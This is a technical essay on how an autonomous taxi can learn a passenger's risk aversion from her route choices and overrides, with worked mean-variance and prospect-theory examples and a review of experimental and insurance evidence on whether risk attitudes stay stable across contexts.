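Capponi and colleagues tested their method on a small map with three destinations and candidate values of θ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They compared the regret of three strategies: ignoring risk, planning for the average θ without interacting with the passenger, and using the full solution, in which the passenger can override the car and teach it her type. Each of their three plots varies the prior probability of one candidate value and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two.

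The full solution had the lowest regret throughout, and the car that ignored risk had the highest. Ignoring risk did little harm when θ was very likely to be 0.01, but much more when it was very likely to be 0.2. The car that planned for the average type matched the informed car when the prior put almost all the probability on one value. It did better when θ = 0.01 was nearly ruled out than when all three values were equally likely. With 0.01 nearly ruled out, it planned for θ = 0.15, which is fairly close to both remaining values. With equal probabilities, it planned for about 0.103, which suits a passenger with θ = 0.01 badly.

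The running example has a similar pattern. Here p is the probability that the passenger is bold, and q is one minute.

| p | Car ignores risk | Car plans for the average type | Best default with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The order of the strategies is unsurprising, because correct calculations would give the same order on any map. Without overrides, planning for the average θ gives the best average score, so the car that ignores risk can match that score but not beat it. The full solution can't do worse than either strategy, because the plans it optimizes over include one in which the passenger never intervenes.

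This assumes that nobody overrides the car that ignores risk. The formula in the paper's appendix includes the passenger's actions for that car, but not for the one that plans for the average type. In the running example with equal priors, overrides would give the car that ignores risk a regret of 0.5, below the other car's 1. The reported order is the reverse, which suggests that nobody overrode the car that ignores risk. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the order, but they depend on the map and on q, and the simulation's description gives no value for q.

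#### When the model is wrong

The simulation had no human participants. The simulated passenger had one of the three candidate values, minimised exactly the score that the car expected, and knew the car's belief. The prior was also correct. These conditions are right for checking that the method solves the problem it was designed for, but the simulation didn't test how it performs when the passenger doesn't fit the model.

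The car can misjudge a passenger whose θ is only slightly different from a value it considers. Suppose it considers only 0.01 and 0.05, but her θ is 0.015. She scores the risky road at 36 and the steady one at 36.5, so she slightly prefers the risky road, but not enough to give up a minute for it. She therefore stays silent, and the ideal car becomes certain that her θ is 0.05.

At the next fork, suppose one road has a mean of 30 and a variance of 400, and the other a mean of 40 and a variance of 100. The car expects her scores to be 50 and 45, so it takes the second road. Her actual scores are 36 and 41.5, so she overrides. The car had given an override zero probability, so Bayes' rule can't be used to update its belief. A car with the noisy-choice model would still give the coefficient 0.01 a probability of 0.21 after her first silence, and could now raise it. Both of the values it considers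 are wrong, but 0.01 is closer and would give her the roads she wants at both forks.

Regret can be calculated only in simulations, because it requires the passenger's true θ. A trial with real passengers would need observable measures, such as the satisfaction ratings and intervention counts that Schwager and colleagues used. These also need careful interpretation, because a falling number of overrides could mean that the car has learned what its passengers want or that they have given up correcting it.

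## When the attitude to risk changes with the trip

Suppose a passenger picks the steady road on Monday and the risky one on Thursday. The roads may have differed while her risk-aversion coefficient θ stayed the same. She may have had the same goal both days, such as arriving on time, which called for caution on one day and a gamble on the other. Or she may have come to mind uncertainty less. The car's prediction for Friday depends on which explanation it uses.

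In the simplest case, the roads change but the passenger's attitude to risk doesn't. A passenger with θ = 0.015 narrowly prefers the risky road. If rain raises that road's variance from 400 to 500, its score rises from 36 to 37.5, above the steady road's 36.5, and she switches to the steady road. If the car uses the new variance, it correctly infers that her θ is above 5/400, or 0.0125. If it still uses the dry-weather variance, it wrongly infers that her θ is above 0.017. Better traffic data would fix this error without any change to the 2017 model.

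### A fixed goal that looks like a changing θ

A deadline is harder to deal with. Suppose a passenger cares only about arriving on time, and treat the travel times on the two roads as roughly normal, with the usual means and variances. The chance of missing a deadline d minutes away on a road with mean m and standard deviation σ is

P(late) = 1 − Φ((d − m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The standard deviations are 20 minutes for the risky road and 10 for the steady one. (The normal curve also gives the risky road a 7 percent chance of taking less than no time, so these figures are rough.)

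| Minutes to the deadline | Late on the risky road | Late on the steady road | Her choice | What the choice implies if θ is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46% | 62% | Risky | θ below 0.017 |
| 40 | 31% | 31% | Either | Nothing |
| 50 | 16% | 7% | Steady | θ above 0.017 |

She looks cautious when she has 50 minutes and reckless when she has 32. With only 32 minutes, the steady road will probably make her late, so her best chance of arriving on time is the road whose travel time varies more. No single value of θ fits both choices. A car that had watched her take the steady road for a month of relaxed trips would choose it again on the day she had 32 minutes, raising her chance of being late from 46 to 62 percent.

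The reversal can also happen within one ride. If she sets off with 50 minutes to spare and a jam takes up 18 of them before the fork, she reaches the fork with 32 left and now wants the risky road. To anticipate this, the car has to include elapsed time in its state, as it also had to for the variance of a whole trip.

Most people care about the length of the trip as well as the deadline. One way to write that is

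score = E[C] + L · P(late)

where L is the number of minutes she would add to her average trip to avoid certain lateness. With L = 60 and a 50-minute deadline, the roads score 39.5 and 39.0, so she takes the steady one. With a 40-minute deadline she takes the risky road, because both are equally likely to make her late and it is five minutes faster on average. With a 60-minute deadline she takes the risky road again (34.0 against 35.4), because she now has time to absorb most delays. This passenger is cautious only in a window of deadlines around 50 minutes, which would baffle a car that had never heard of the deadline.

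If she chooses when to leave, the same goal can look like an ordinary, stable dislike of variance. To be on time nine times out of ten, she has to allow about 56 minutes for the risky road and 48 for the steady one. The steady road needs less time whenever she wants more than a 69 percent chance of being on time, so she would choose it for all such trips. Her choices reverse only when something else, such as a meeting that runs late, fixes her departure time.

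All this suggests that the car should ask passengers when they need to arrive, a question they can answer, before it tries to learn anything subtler.

### An experiment with a moving target

People seem to behave this way, though not all of them. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion*, had 35 people play 48 short rounds of a points game. Each round consisted of eight choices between a safe option, which paid a few points with a high probability, and a risky one, which paid more with a low probability. A player who finished a round below its threshold (595, 930, 1,035 or 1,105 points) lost all the points from that round. The researchers measured the pressure on a player as the points she still needed per remaining choice.

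Across all players, this pressure predicted risky choices, but the pattern was much harder to see within individual players. When the researchers sorted each person's choices by pressure, they could not reject a constant level of risk aversion for 25 of the 35 players. This is weak evidence that those players' risk aversion was constant, because 384 choices spread over several levels of pressure and eight pairs of options leave few choices to compare in each combination.

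The researchers then fitted a model in which each player has a fixed valuation of every possible final total, which determines her willingness to gamble. The model fit much better when the valuation could differ between players, but letting it also differ between the four thresholds did not improve the fit significantly. So one fixed valuation per player was enough to produce risk-taking that changed from choice to choice.

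One group of players placed little value on totals below the threshold and gambled more as the pressure rose. The others mostly collected points and paid the threshold little attention. Suppose the last choice of a round offered 180 points with probability 0.6 or 260 with probability 0.35. In the fitted model, players in the first group chose the riskier option more often once they needed more than 180 points, because the safer one could no longer get them to the threshold. Players in the second group hardly changed their behaviour. Even when only the riskier option could reach the threshold, people chose it just 75 percent of the time.

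A taxi company would probably carry both kinds of passenger, so the car has to learn how much a deadline matters to each passenger, which is L in the formula above, as well as what the deadline is. The experiment is limited evidence, partly because every player got a flat 10 euros regardless of her score. The fitted model also assumed that each player's way of deciding stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a fixed goal can explain shifting choices but doesn't test that explanation against a goal that drifts.

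### Letting θ vary

Some changes in the passenger's attitude to risk will remain even when the car accounts for the roads and the deadline. There are several ways to model these changes, and the right one depends on what the car can observe.

If it can see what kind of trip this is, it can make θ a function of the context:

θ(x) = θ₀ · exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here θ₀ is the passenger's baseline, each x describes the trip (x₁ might be 1 for a ride to an airport and 0 for any other), and each weight w sets how much that feature changes θ. The exponential keeps θ positive. With w₁ = 1.6, a trip to the airport multiplies θ by about five. A passenger with a baseline of 0.01 is the bold type on her way home and the cautious type, with θ = 0.05, on her way to the airport.

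If the weights are the same for everybody, the company can estimate them from the whole fleet, and the car still has only θ₀ to infer. The car can then use an override on the way home to learn about the passenger's attitude to risk on airport trips too. The departure from Capponi and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the hidden type is still fixed, although it is now a rule instead of a number.

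People may not all react to airports in the same way, however. The car can then keep a separate θ for each kind of trip and link them through a shared prior:

ln θ = m + u + v

In this formula, m is the average of ln θ over all passengers, u is the part of a passenger's deviation that follows her everywhere, and v is the part that belongs to her on one kind of trip. If u has variance A and v has variance B, her values of ln θ on two kinds of trip have the correlation

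r = A / (A + B)

and once the car knows her θ on one kind of trip, its best estimate for another is

m + r · (ln θ_known − m)

Suppose the median passenger has a θ of 0.02, and the standard deviation of ln θ is 1. A passenger whose commutes indicate a θ of 0.054 is one standard deviation above the median. If r is 0.8, the estimate for her first airport trip is about 0.045. If r is 0.2, it is about 0.024, close to the 0.02 estimated for a stranger. Setting r = 1 gives the fixed θ again, and setting r = 0 means estimating θ from scratch for each kind of trip.

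Finally, her θ may change for reasons that the car can't see, such as a frightening ride in somebody else's car. The belief then needs one extra step before each trip:

b⁻(θ) = Σ P(θ | θ̃) · b(θ̃)

Here b is the belief at the end of the last trip, b⁻ is the belief at the start of the new trip, and P(θ | θ̃) is the probability that a passenger who had the value θ̃ now has θ. Bayes' rule then updates b⁻ as usual. With two types and a probability h of switching between trips, b⁻ = (1 − h) · b + h · (1 − b), which moves the belief slightly back towards one half.

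### What it costs to ignore a change

Suppose cautious passengers take the steadier option on 75 percent of trips and bold ones on 25 percent, so each choice shifts the odds between the two types by a factor of 3. The car starts with even odds, and the passenger takes the steadier option ten times in a row. Her attitude then changes, and she takes the riskier option on every later trip. The table shows the probability the car assigns to her being cautious.

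| Trips since the change | Fixed type | 5 percent chance of switching per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99998 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9998 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

After ten consistent trips, the odds in the fixed-type car are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Ten contrary trips bring them back to even, and an eleventh tips them the other way. The car that allows for switching needs only three contrary trips to change its estimate. The delay in the fixed-type car also grows with the number of consistent trips, so it would serve its most regular passengers worst. After 50 consistent trips, it would need 51 contrary ones.

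The difference is larger after conclusive evidence, such as an override in the ideal model. A belief that falls to zero stays there if the type is fixed, but rises to 0.05 by the next trip if the type has a 5 percent chance of switching.

But the switching car's belief levels off at 0.974, however many consistent trips it observes, and falls back to 0.93 before the next trip. A cautious passenger who never changes still takes the riskier option on a quarter of her trips. About once every 84 trips on average, she does so three times running, and the car wrongly concludes that she has become bold. If real changes happen only once in several hundred trips, assuming a 5 percent switching rate makes the car worse at judging her attitude. Someone also has to estimate that rate from passengers who rarely change.

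A switching model is also unsuited to changes that recur with the context. Suppose every fourth trip is to the airport, and the passenger is cautious only on those trips. One airport trip lowers the car's belief that she is bold from 0.97 to about 0.79, and the next three trips raise it again. The car would therefore predict the bold type on every airport trip and be wrong each time. Adding a context feature for airport trips would correct this after one or two of them.

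Separate coefficients also give the car more combinations to keep a belief over. With three candidate values of θ and four kinds of trip, there are 3⁴ = 81, compared with three in the basic model. A passenger who takes 20 rides a year provides only about five of each kind, and the forks on those rides may not be informative. I expect most of those beliefs to stay near the prior, which makes the choice of r more important than anything the car learns later.

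### Whether attitudes carry over: evidence from insurance

Insurance records are useful for studying r because they show the same people making several real choices about risk. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. In 2004 they chose their cover for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability, and decided how to invest their retirement savings. The researchers ranked the options in each domain by how much financial risk they left with the employee, then checked whether employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in the others.

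People's choices in different domains were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation between two domains of 0.16 to 0.26, depending on the method. Similar choices were much more strongly correlated, up to 0.77 for the two kinds of disability cover. Retirement investments had a correlation of at most 0.07 with any of the insurance choices.

If r is 0.2, the formula for the shared prior implies that the car should carry over a fifth of what it has learned. That fraction is probably too low, because each employee made only one choice per domain from a short menu, and such coarse data understate any real correlation. Even if the correlation is weak, an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic facts did. This suggests that a taxi company would learn more from a passenger's rides of another kind than from her age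 or income.

Einav and colleagues also estimated that just over 30 percent of employees could have had a single coefficient of risk aversion in all six domains, even after allowing the general level of risk aversion to differ between domains in the same way for everyone.

A person's general level of risk aversion does seem to differ between contexts. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compared the deductibles that households chose for their home and car insurance (a deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays itself). It rejected the hypothesis that households had the same risk preferences in both contexts, and found that many were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The test relies on a model of how often households expect to claim, so a household that misjudges its chance of a burglary would look as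 if its attitude to risk differed between home and car. The result held under several other assumptions.

The weights w capture a shift that everyone shares. Individual differences in the shift require the separate coefficients, and these differences seem to depend on the size of the stakes. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) examines three deductible choices and two choices of liability limit, which involve far larger sums. Households' ranking by willingness to bear risk was stable between choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not between those with very different stakes.

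The mean-variance formula can't produce that result. It predicts that everyone becomes more cautious as the stakes grow, but that passengers stay in the same order, from the lowest θ to the highest. If passengers resemble these households, a hundred choices about five-minute delays would be little help in predicting who will risk missing a flight.

The switching rate h should reflect how stable a passenger's attitude to risk is over time. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. People's own reports of how much risk they take were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks, and different measures agreed poorly with each other. This is a problem for the taxi, which observes behaviour. But a noisy task can give different results even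 when the person hasn't changed, so a car that treats every reversal as a switch would mistake noise for a change in attitude.

Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found that people's risk preferences were inconsistent across measurement methods, partly because people changed their strategy from one method to the next. They suggest that people may construct a preference when asked for one. On that view, a passenger would have no general θ for the car to infer, only habits tied to particular situations.

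### Evidence from route choice

Studies of travel time come closer to the taxi's problem. *Route choice decision under travel time uncertainty* (de Palma and Picard, 2005) reports a survey of people in the Paris area about routes that differed in average travel time and variability. Absolute risk aversion was estimated to be constant, which is consistent with translation invariance and the entropic measure.

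A constant attitude to risk here means one that is constant within one kind of decision. *Eliciting Risk Attitudes from Route Choices over Simulated Driving Choices* (Dixit, Harb and colleagues, 2013) summarises work in which the same respondents' risk aversion differed significantly between routes and financial portfolios, and was larger for business appointments. De Palma and Picard explain drivers' dislike of variable travel times by their dislike of variable arrival times, which make a business trip harder to plan or a doctor's appointment more costly. The higher coefficient for appointments may well reflect the deadline effect, since the formula used to measure it doesn't include a deadline.

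The survey's questions were hypothetical, and Dixit and colleagues wanted choices with consequences. They put 272 drivers from Orlando and Atlanta in a driving simulator and offered a wage of $4, $5 or $6 for each completed drive. One road had a toll but no delays. On the other, there was a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 that a school bus would appear and reduce the driver's pay to $0.25. With a wage of $5, a toll of $1.90 and a 0.5 probability of a bus, for example, the toll road paid $3.10 for certain, while the other road paid about $2.63 on average. Each driver made three such choices for money.

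Drivers varied in their attitudes to risk, and their age and their earnings so far in the session explained much of the variation. There was no structural difference between the two cities. The effect of earnings appeared within just three short drives, with at most $18 at stake. However, the penalty depended only on the bus and not on how long the drive took, so the experiment measured attitudes to money in a traffic setting, and a passenger may feel differently about losing time.

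The best evidence against strong context dependence also comes from Dixit and colleagues, in *Measuring Risk Aversion to Guide Transportation Policy* (2015). They compared ordinary lotteries with simulated route choices, and students with members of the driving public. The groups differed at first, but their risk-taking converged after very little repetition. Some of what looks like a context-specific attitude may therefore be unfamiliarity with the task. A taxi company could allow for this by giving less weight to a passenger's first few rides.

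In some experiments, the sign of θ seems to change. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020) describes a simulated route-choice experiment from 2002, in which people avoided risk when the alternative route was faster but riskier, and sought risk when it was slower but riskier. With any positive θ, a road that is slower on average and more variable always scores worse, so the second result requires a negative θ. In a laboratory experiment on departure times in *Study on departure time choice behavior in commute problem* (2020), commuters also behaved as if they preferred risk when the capacity of a bottleneck was uncertain. A car whose candidate values of θ are all positive would have to treat such choices as mistakes.

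### Recent work on drivers and passengers

Research on automated driving has mostly looked at driving style, which is easier to vary in a simulator than a whole journey. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people rated their trust and comfort as a simulated car drove them along rural roads in different traffic and weather. They trusted a passive style most. Bad weather significantly lowered the ratings of every other style, especially the sporty one. A fixed θ could explain this, because fast cornering is riskier on a wet road. The ratings alone therefore don't show that anyone's attitude to risk changed.

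*Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) studied how drivers react when another car cuts in, when they risk a rear-end collision and when they change lanes. It models a decision as evidence that builds up gradually until it reaches a threshold. Drivers with high risk sensitivity gathered evidence faster and acted on less of it, so they avoided the danger sooner. This supports the idea that risk sensitivity is a personal trait that shows up in several kinds of emergency, but split-second braking is very different from choosing a road with an uncertain travel time.

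*Drive My Way* (2026) has data that might help to connect the two. The data cover thirty drivers with varied backgrounds, recorded in similar, demanding situations, and include profiles of their long-term driving habits. If the same people appear in enough different situations, the recordings could give a direct estimate of r for driving, to use instead of one from dental insurance.

Some designers avoid the question by limiting when a preference applies. *RESPOND* (2025), a driving system built on a language model, learns a driver's style from a guided episode of 20 steps and reuses it only while its measure of risk stays below 0.75.

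The simulator study of rural roads also gives companies reason to be wary of a shortcut, learning θ from how a customer drives her own car. When the researchers replayed participants' own driving to them as if the automated car were doing it, the participants rated the car's awareness of the situation significantly lower than they rated that of the passive style. Moving from the driver's seat to the passenger's may itself be a change of context.

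## How people respond to risk, and what their choices cannot reveal

The mean-variance score assumes that a passenger knows how widely travel times vary on each road, and that a trip faster than average bothers her as much as one that is slower by the same amount. Psychologists have found that people often respond to risk in ways that this score can't reproduce. The best-known description of these responses is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

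### Cumulative prospect theory

In this theory, a person judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as the arrival time she was expecting. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). She also gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A gain or loss of x minutes has the value

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and −κ · |x|^a for a loss

and a probability p has the weight

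w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from choices between money gambles. They found a = 0.88, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, and κ = 2.25, so losses count for more than twice as much as gains. They found γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so a 5 percent chance of a loss counts as about 11 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 85 percent. With several possible losses, the theory weights each one by w of the chance of doing at least that badly minus w of the chance of doing worse, which is why it is called cumulative.

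Suppose these numbers also describe a passenger who is running late. One road will make her 10 minutes late for certain. The other has an 80 percent chance of making her 13 minutes late and otherwise gets her there on time. The certain road has a value of −17.1 and the gamble −14.4, so she gambles, even though the gamble makes her 10.4 minutes late on average. On another day, she can be 5 minutes late for certain or take a 5 percent chance of being 80 minutes late. The values are −9.3 and −11.9, so she takes the certain road, even though the gamble would make her only 4 minutes late on average.

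No single risk-aversion coefficient θ fits both choices, because the first requires θ below about −0.015 and the second requires θ above 0.003.

The reference point can also reverse a choice. Suppose that on the first day the taxi's app had promised an arrival time 10 minutes later. The certain road would then be exactly on time, with a value of 0. The gamble would make her 3 minutes late 80 percent of the time and 10 minutes early otherwise, with a value of about −2.0. She would therefore take the certain road, even though only the promise has changed. Under mean-variance, the promise would make no difference.

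To fit this more realistic theory to its passenger, a taxi has to estimate up to five parameters and a reference point, whereas the mean-variance model has one coefficient. A few overrides a month won't provide enough evidence to estimate them all.

### Fitting risk models to drivers

Two studies from before 2025 tested whether models with risk attitudes predict drivers better than models without them. In one, Singh and colleagues had ten people drive a simulated car behind an erratic leader. The participants had to follow as closely as possible without a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader randomly carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. (Majumdar, Singh and two colleagues had tried the same game in 2017 with simpler vehicle physics.)

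Participants practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data for the models and another to provide test data. The risk-sensitive model used a coherent risk measure and learned its set of possible probabilities from each participant's driving. The comparison model assumed that the participant minimised average cost under the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than the rival model for all ten participants. Its errors were 3 to 22 percent smaller, averaging about 11 percent. The improvement was largest for drivers it had identified as averse to risk or to unknown probabilities. One of these drivers stayed about six car lengths behind the car in front, while a participant who seemed neutral about risk stayed about three lengths behind. Adjusting only the weights on distance, speed and smoothness did not reproduce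 the cautious driver's behaviour. The risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse than the rival on this driver, but only when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

The cautious driver behaved as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. This could reflect a dislike of risk or a wrong belief about how often the leader braked. A minute of driving contains about 40 manoeuvres, of which about 12 should be braking, so participants would rarely have seen the leader brake in half of them by chance. But they could learn the odds only by watching the leader, and frightening manoeuvres may be easier to remember. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could be read as a test of reactions to either risk or unknown probabilities. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from letting the model's drivers hold wrong beliefs.

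#### A light that might turn red

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5 or 95 percent of the time. One version of the question gave no probability, another stated it, and a third described how many earlier drivers the light had caught (19 out of 380, for example). Every participant answered all three versions, once with an eight-second limit and once without.

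Most people chose to stop in every version. Stopping was the better choice on average at 95 percent but the worse one at 5 percent, and people stopped even when they knew the figure. When the two options were far apart in average value, people picked the better one 93 percent of the time, so they seemed to be paying attention.

The researchers then fitted a plain noisy-choice model, in which people care only about averages, and a version that added prospect theory's values and weights. The log KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of people who stopped (lower is better) was −3.3 for the plain model and −5.7 with prospect theory. The whole advantage came from the 5 percent light, where the plain model can't predict that more than half of people will choose the option with the lower average.

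This is good evidence against the assumption that people care only about averages, but it doesn't show that a model needs more than one coefficient. Suppose the fine for lateness were $40. Accelerating at the 5 percent light has a mean cost of $25 and a variance of 11,875, so a mean-variance driver would stop if her θ were above 0.0013 per dollar. She would also stop at the 95 percent light, as most participants did. The study didn't include a mean-variance model. People may also stop because running a red light is dangerous or wrong, and the payoffs include neither reason.

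Drivers who accelerate at the 95 percent light would be harder for a mean-variance model to explain, because it would need a negative θ. Kwon and colleagues simulated such drivers, and the model with prospect theory fitted them better too.

#### Building a tower of cups

In the same paper, people built a tower together with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it earned 21 on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower. Ten people then worked with the real robot, and they built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. When the robot anticipated this, the pairs finished sooner and the arm travelled less far, because it reached for the same cup as its partner less often.

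With the 1992 parameter values, prospect theory wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower in this task. It weights a 20 percent chance of a gain as 26 percent, which gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, but most participants chose the stable one. The model succeeded because the researchers fitted its parameters to their own participants. A mean-variance model explains the majority's choice with any θ above 0.0006 per point. The researchers warn that a model with more parameters could overfit when data are scarce, as they normally would be in a taxi.

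On this evidence, one coefficient may be good enough for a passenger who chooses between two ordinary roads. It is more likely to fail when every option will make her late or when one road has a small chance of a very long delay.

### Inferring a partner's bias, and getting it wrong

In these studies, researchers fitted the models after people had acted. A taxi has to estimate the passenger's attitude while working with her. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that does this for a partner whose bias it doesn't know, with prospect theory as the model of the bias. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others.) 

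In simulations, this agent coordinated better, followed its partner's risk preferences more closely, and was more predictable than an agent that assumed its partner was rational. These results come only from simulated partners, whose biases the experimenters programmed.

In a companion study, Smith and Zhang examined what happens when the inference is wrong. They summarise it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They trained one robot to work with risk-averse partners and another with risk-seeking ones, then paired each robot with people of both kinds. The analysis covers 38 people, who each played seven games in which the human and the robot pursued a target together.

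A robot with the wrong model of its partner lowered the team's rewards and completed fewer tasks. Games took longer, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. Teams also took more risks when the human was risk-averse and fewer when the human was risk-seeking, the opposite of what each person wanted. A car that learns the wrong θ could therefore do worse than its passengers would expect of a car that never tried to learn it, although the study compared only right and wrong models and did not test a robot with no model.

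The researchers could not choose their participants' attitudes to risk, so they produced them by telling some people that a large penalty was likely and others that a small penalty was unlikely. They excluded eight people whose play didn't fit this information. The "risk-averse" participants were therefore people who believed that the game was dangerous, yet the robot that suited them was one trained for partners who dislike risk. Treating the belief as a dislike of risk worked well enough for the experiment, which suggests that a taxi would find it hard to tell whether a passenger dislikes risk or believes the ride is dangerous.

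A robot may not earn a person's trust even if it correctly models their attitude to risk. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated the trust of people who weigh danger differently from their robot. Trust was very low when a risk-averse human was paired with a risk-taking robot, especially when the threat was high. In the same simulations, trust was also low when both were extremely risk-averse. The robot planned for the average outcome, but the human judged it by what actually happened, so its precautions usually looked excessive.

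A cautious passenger could have the same experience. With the simplest distributions for the two roads, the risky road takes 10 minutes half the time, and on those days the steady road takes at least 15 minutes longer. If she checks the traffic afterwards, she will find that the car took the slower road on half her trips, even though it followed her preference exactly.

### Measuring the risk that people feel

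Researchers can also ask people how risky a ride feels instead of inferring it from their choices. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people videos of an automated car in 105 scripted motorway events, such as another vehicle merging and then braking hard. The participants rated the most dangerous moment in each short clip, which produced 141,628 usable ratings.

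A rating of the worst moment can be the same for a brief scare and a long period of unease. A six-second clip with risk at 8 out of 10 for one second and 2 for the other five gets the same rating as a clip with risk at 8 throughout. Adding up the risk second by second gives 18 for the first clip and 48 for the second.

The researchers reconstructed how risk changed during each event by adding together curves that rise quickly and fade slowly. The event's script determined when each curve began. The curve shapes came from a separate simulator study, in which 25 people reported risk continuously with a handset. On nine simulator events set aside for testing, the reconstruction was off by an average of 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The test was somewhat easier because the reconstruction also used the true values at the start and end of each event. It also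 covered only one of the four types of event in the online study.

Risk ratings changed over time in different ways for different types of event, even when their peaks were similar. A neural network that predicted the reconstructed risk from the vehicles' movements relied more on signs of conflict while risk was rising and more on signs of stability while it was falling. A car that uses one fixed formula for perceived danger may therefore miss part of what its passenger feels.

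The simulator study also recorded pupil size and heart rate. Pupils typically widened 0.4 seconds before the reconstructed risk rose, and heart rate lagged the rise by 2.5 seconds. Across the nine events, neither signal's peak was significantly related to the peak risk. A camera tracking a passenger's pupils might detect when she becomes uneasy, but these results give little reason to think it could measure how uneasy she is.

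None of this gives the car a value of θ. The ratings concern danger in traffic, while θ in the two-route example concerns uncertain travel time. Someone may also give a high rating because they think a crash is likely, or because they find the thought of one very unpleasant even though they think it unlikely.

### What choices leave open

The mean-variance model has the same ambiguity, and a short calculation shows why more data of the same kind won't remove it. Suppose a passenger believes that every variance is k times its true size. She scores a road as

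E[C] + θ · k · Var[C]

The car can observe her choices, which depend only on the product θ · k. A passenger with θ = 0.01 who thinks both variances are twice their true size scores the risky road at 30 + 0.01 × 800 = 38 and the steady one at 35 + 0.01 × 200 = 37. A passenger with θ = 0.02 and accurate beliefs gives the roads the same scores. Both passengers take the steady road, and they would make the same choice at every other fork as long as the first passenger's exaggeration stayed the same. A car that assumes accurate beliefs will eventually become certain that θ is 0.02 for both.

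This does no harm if the car only has to predict her next choice. It matters when her belief changes, for example because she has used the road for a month and found it less erratic than she feared. To the car, that would look like a change in θ.

Other causes can also make a bold passenger with θ = 0.01 look cautious:

- Habit. If she finds a familiar road worth three extra minutes, and the steady road is the familiar one, its score falls from 36 to 33, below the risky road's 34.
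- Impatience. Suppose every minute at a standstill is as bad for her as two minutes of driving, and the risky road's slow outcome includes six minutes at a standstill. Its outcomes then feel like 10 and 56 minutes, and its score rises to about 38.
- A mistaken average. If she thinks the risky road takes three minutes longer on average than it does, its score rises to 37.

Her errors are a separate problem. In the noisy-choice model, when choosing takes no effort, a passenger with θ = 0.02 and a sensitivity λ of 1 picks the steady road 73 percent of the time. A passenger with θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 picks it equally often, because she cares far more about the variance but chooses far less carefully. We therefore can't tell them apart by repeating the same fork, but we can by offering a different one. If the choice is between 30 minutes with a variance of 400 and 40 minutes with a variance of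 100, the careful passenger picks the steadier road 2 percent of the time and the careless passenger picks it 62 percent of the time.

People may also misjudge how the other party will respond to them. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, by Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, combines prospect theory with limited reasoning about other players, and uses the combined model to infer people's rewards. A passenger who doesn't realise that the car is learning from her silence could look more cautious, or bolder, than she is. Each added explanation makes the model more realistic but gives the car another way to account for the same choice.

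### What would separate the explanations

A car can learn more by offering the passenger different forks. Suppose a longer trip offers one road with a mean of 60 minutes and a variance of 1,000, and another with a mean of 75 minutes and a variance of 100. The switching point is 15/900, or about 0.017, the same as at the original fork. If her choice depends only on θ, she should take the steadier road at both forks or at neither. If she chooses differently at the two forks, that suggests something else affects her choice, such as a habit worth a fixed number of minutes to her.

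The car can also display accurate figures for both roads, which should change the choice of someone with a mistaken belief. The table shows what four passengers would do if they made no errors and believed the display.

| Passenger | Original fork | Longer trip | Original fork with figures displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.02, accurate beliefs | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| θ = 0.01, doubles every variance | Steady | Steady | Risky |
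| θ = 0.01, adds 3 minutes to the more variable road's average | Steady | Risky | Risky |
| θ = 0.01, habit worth 3 minutes favours the steadier road | Steady | Risky | Steady |

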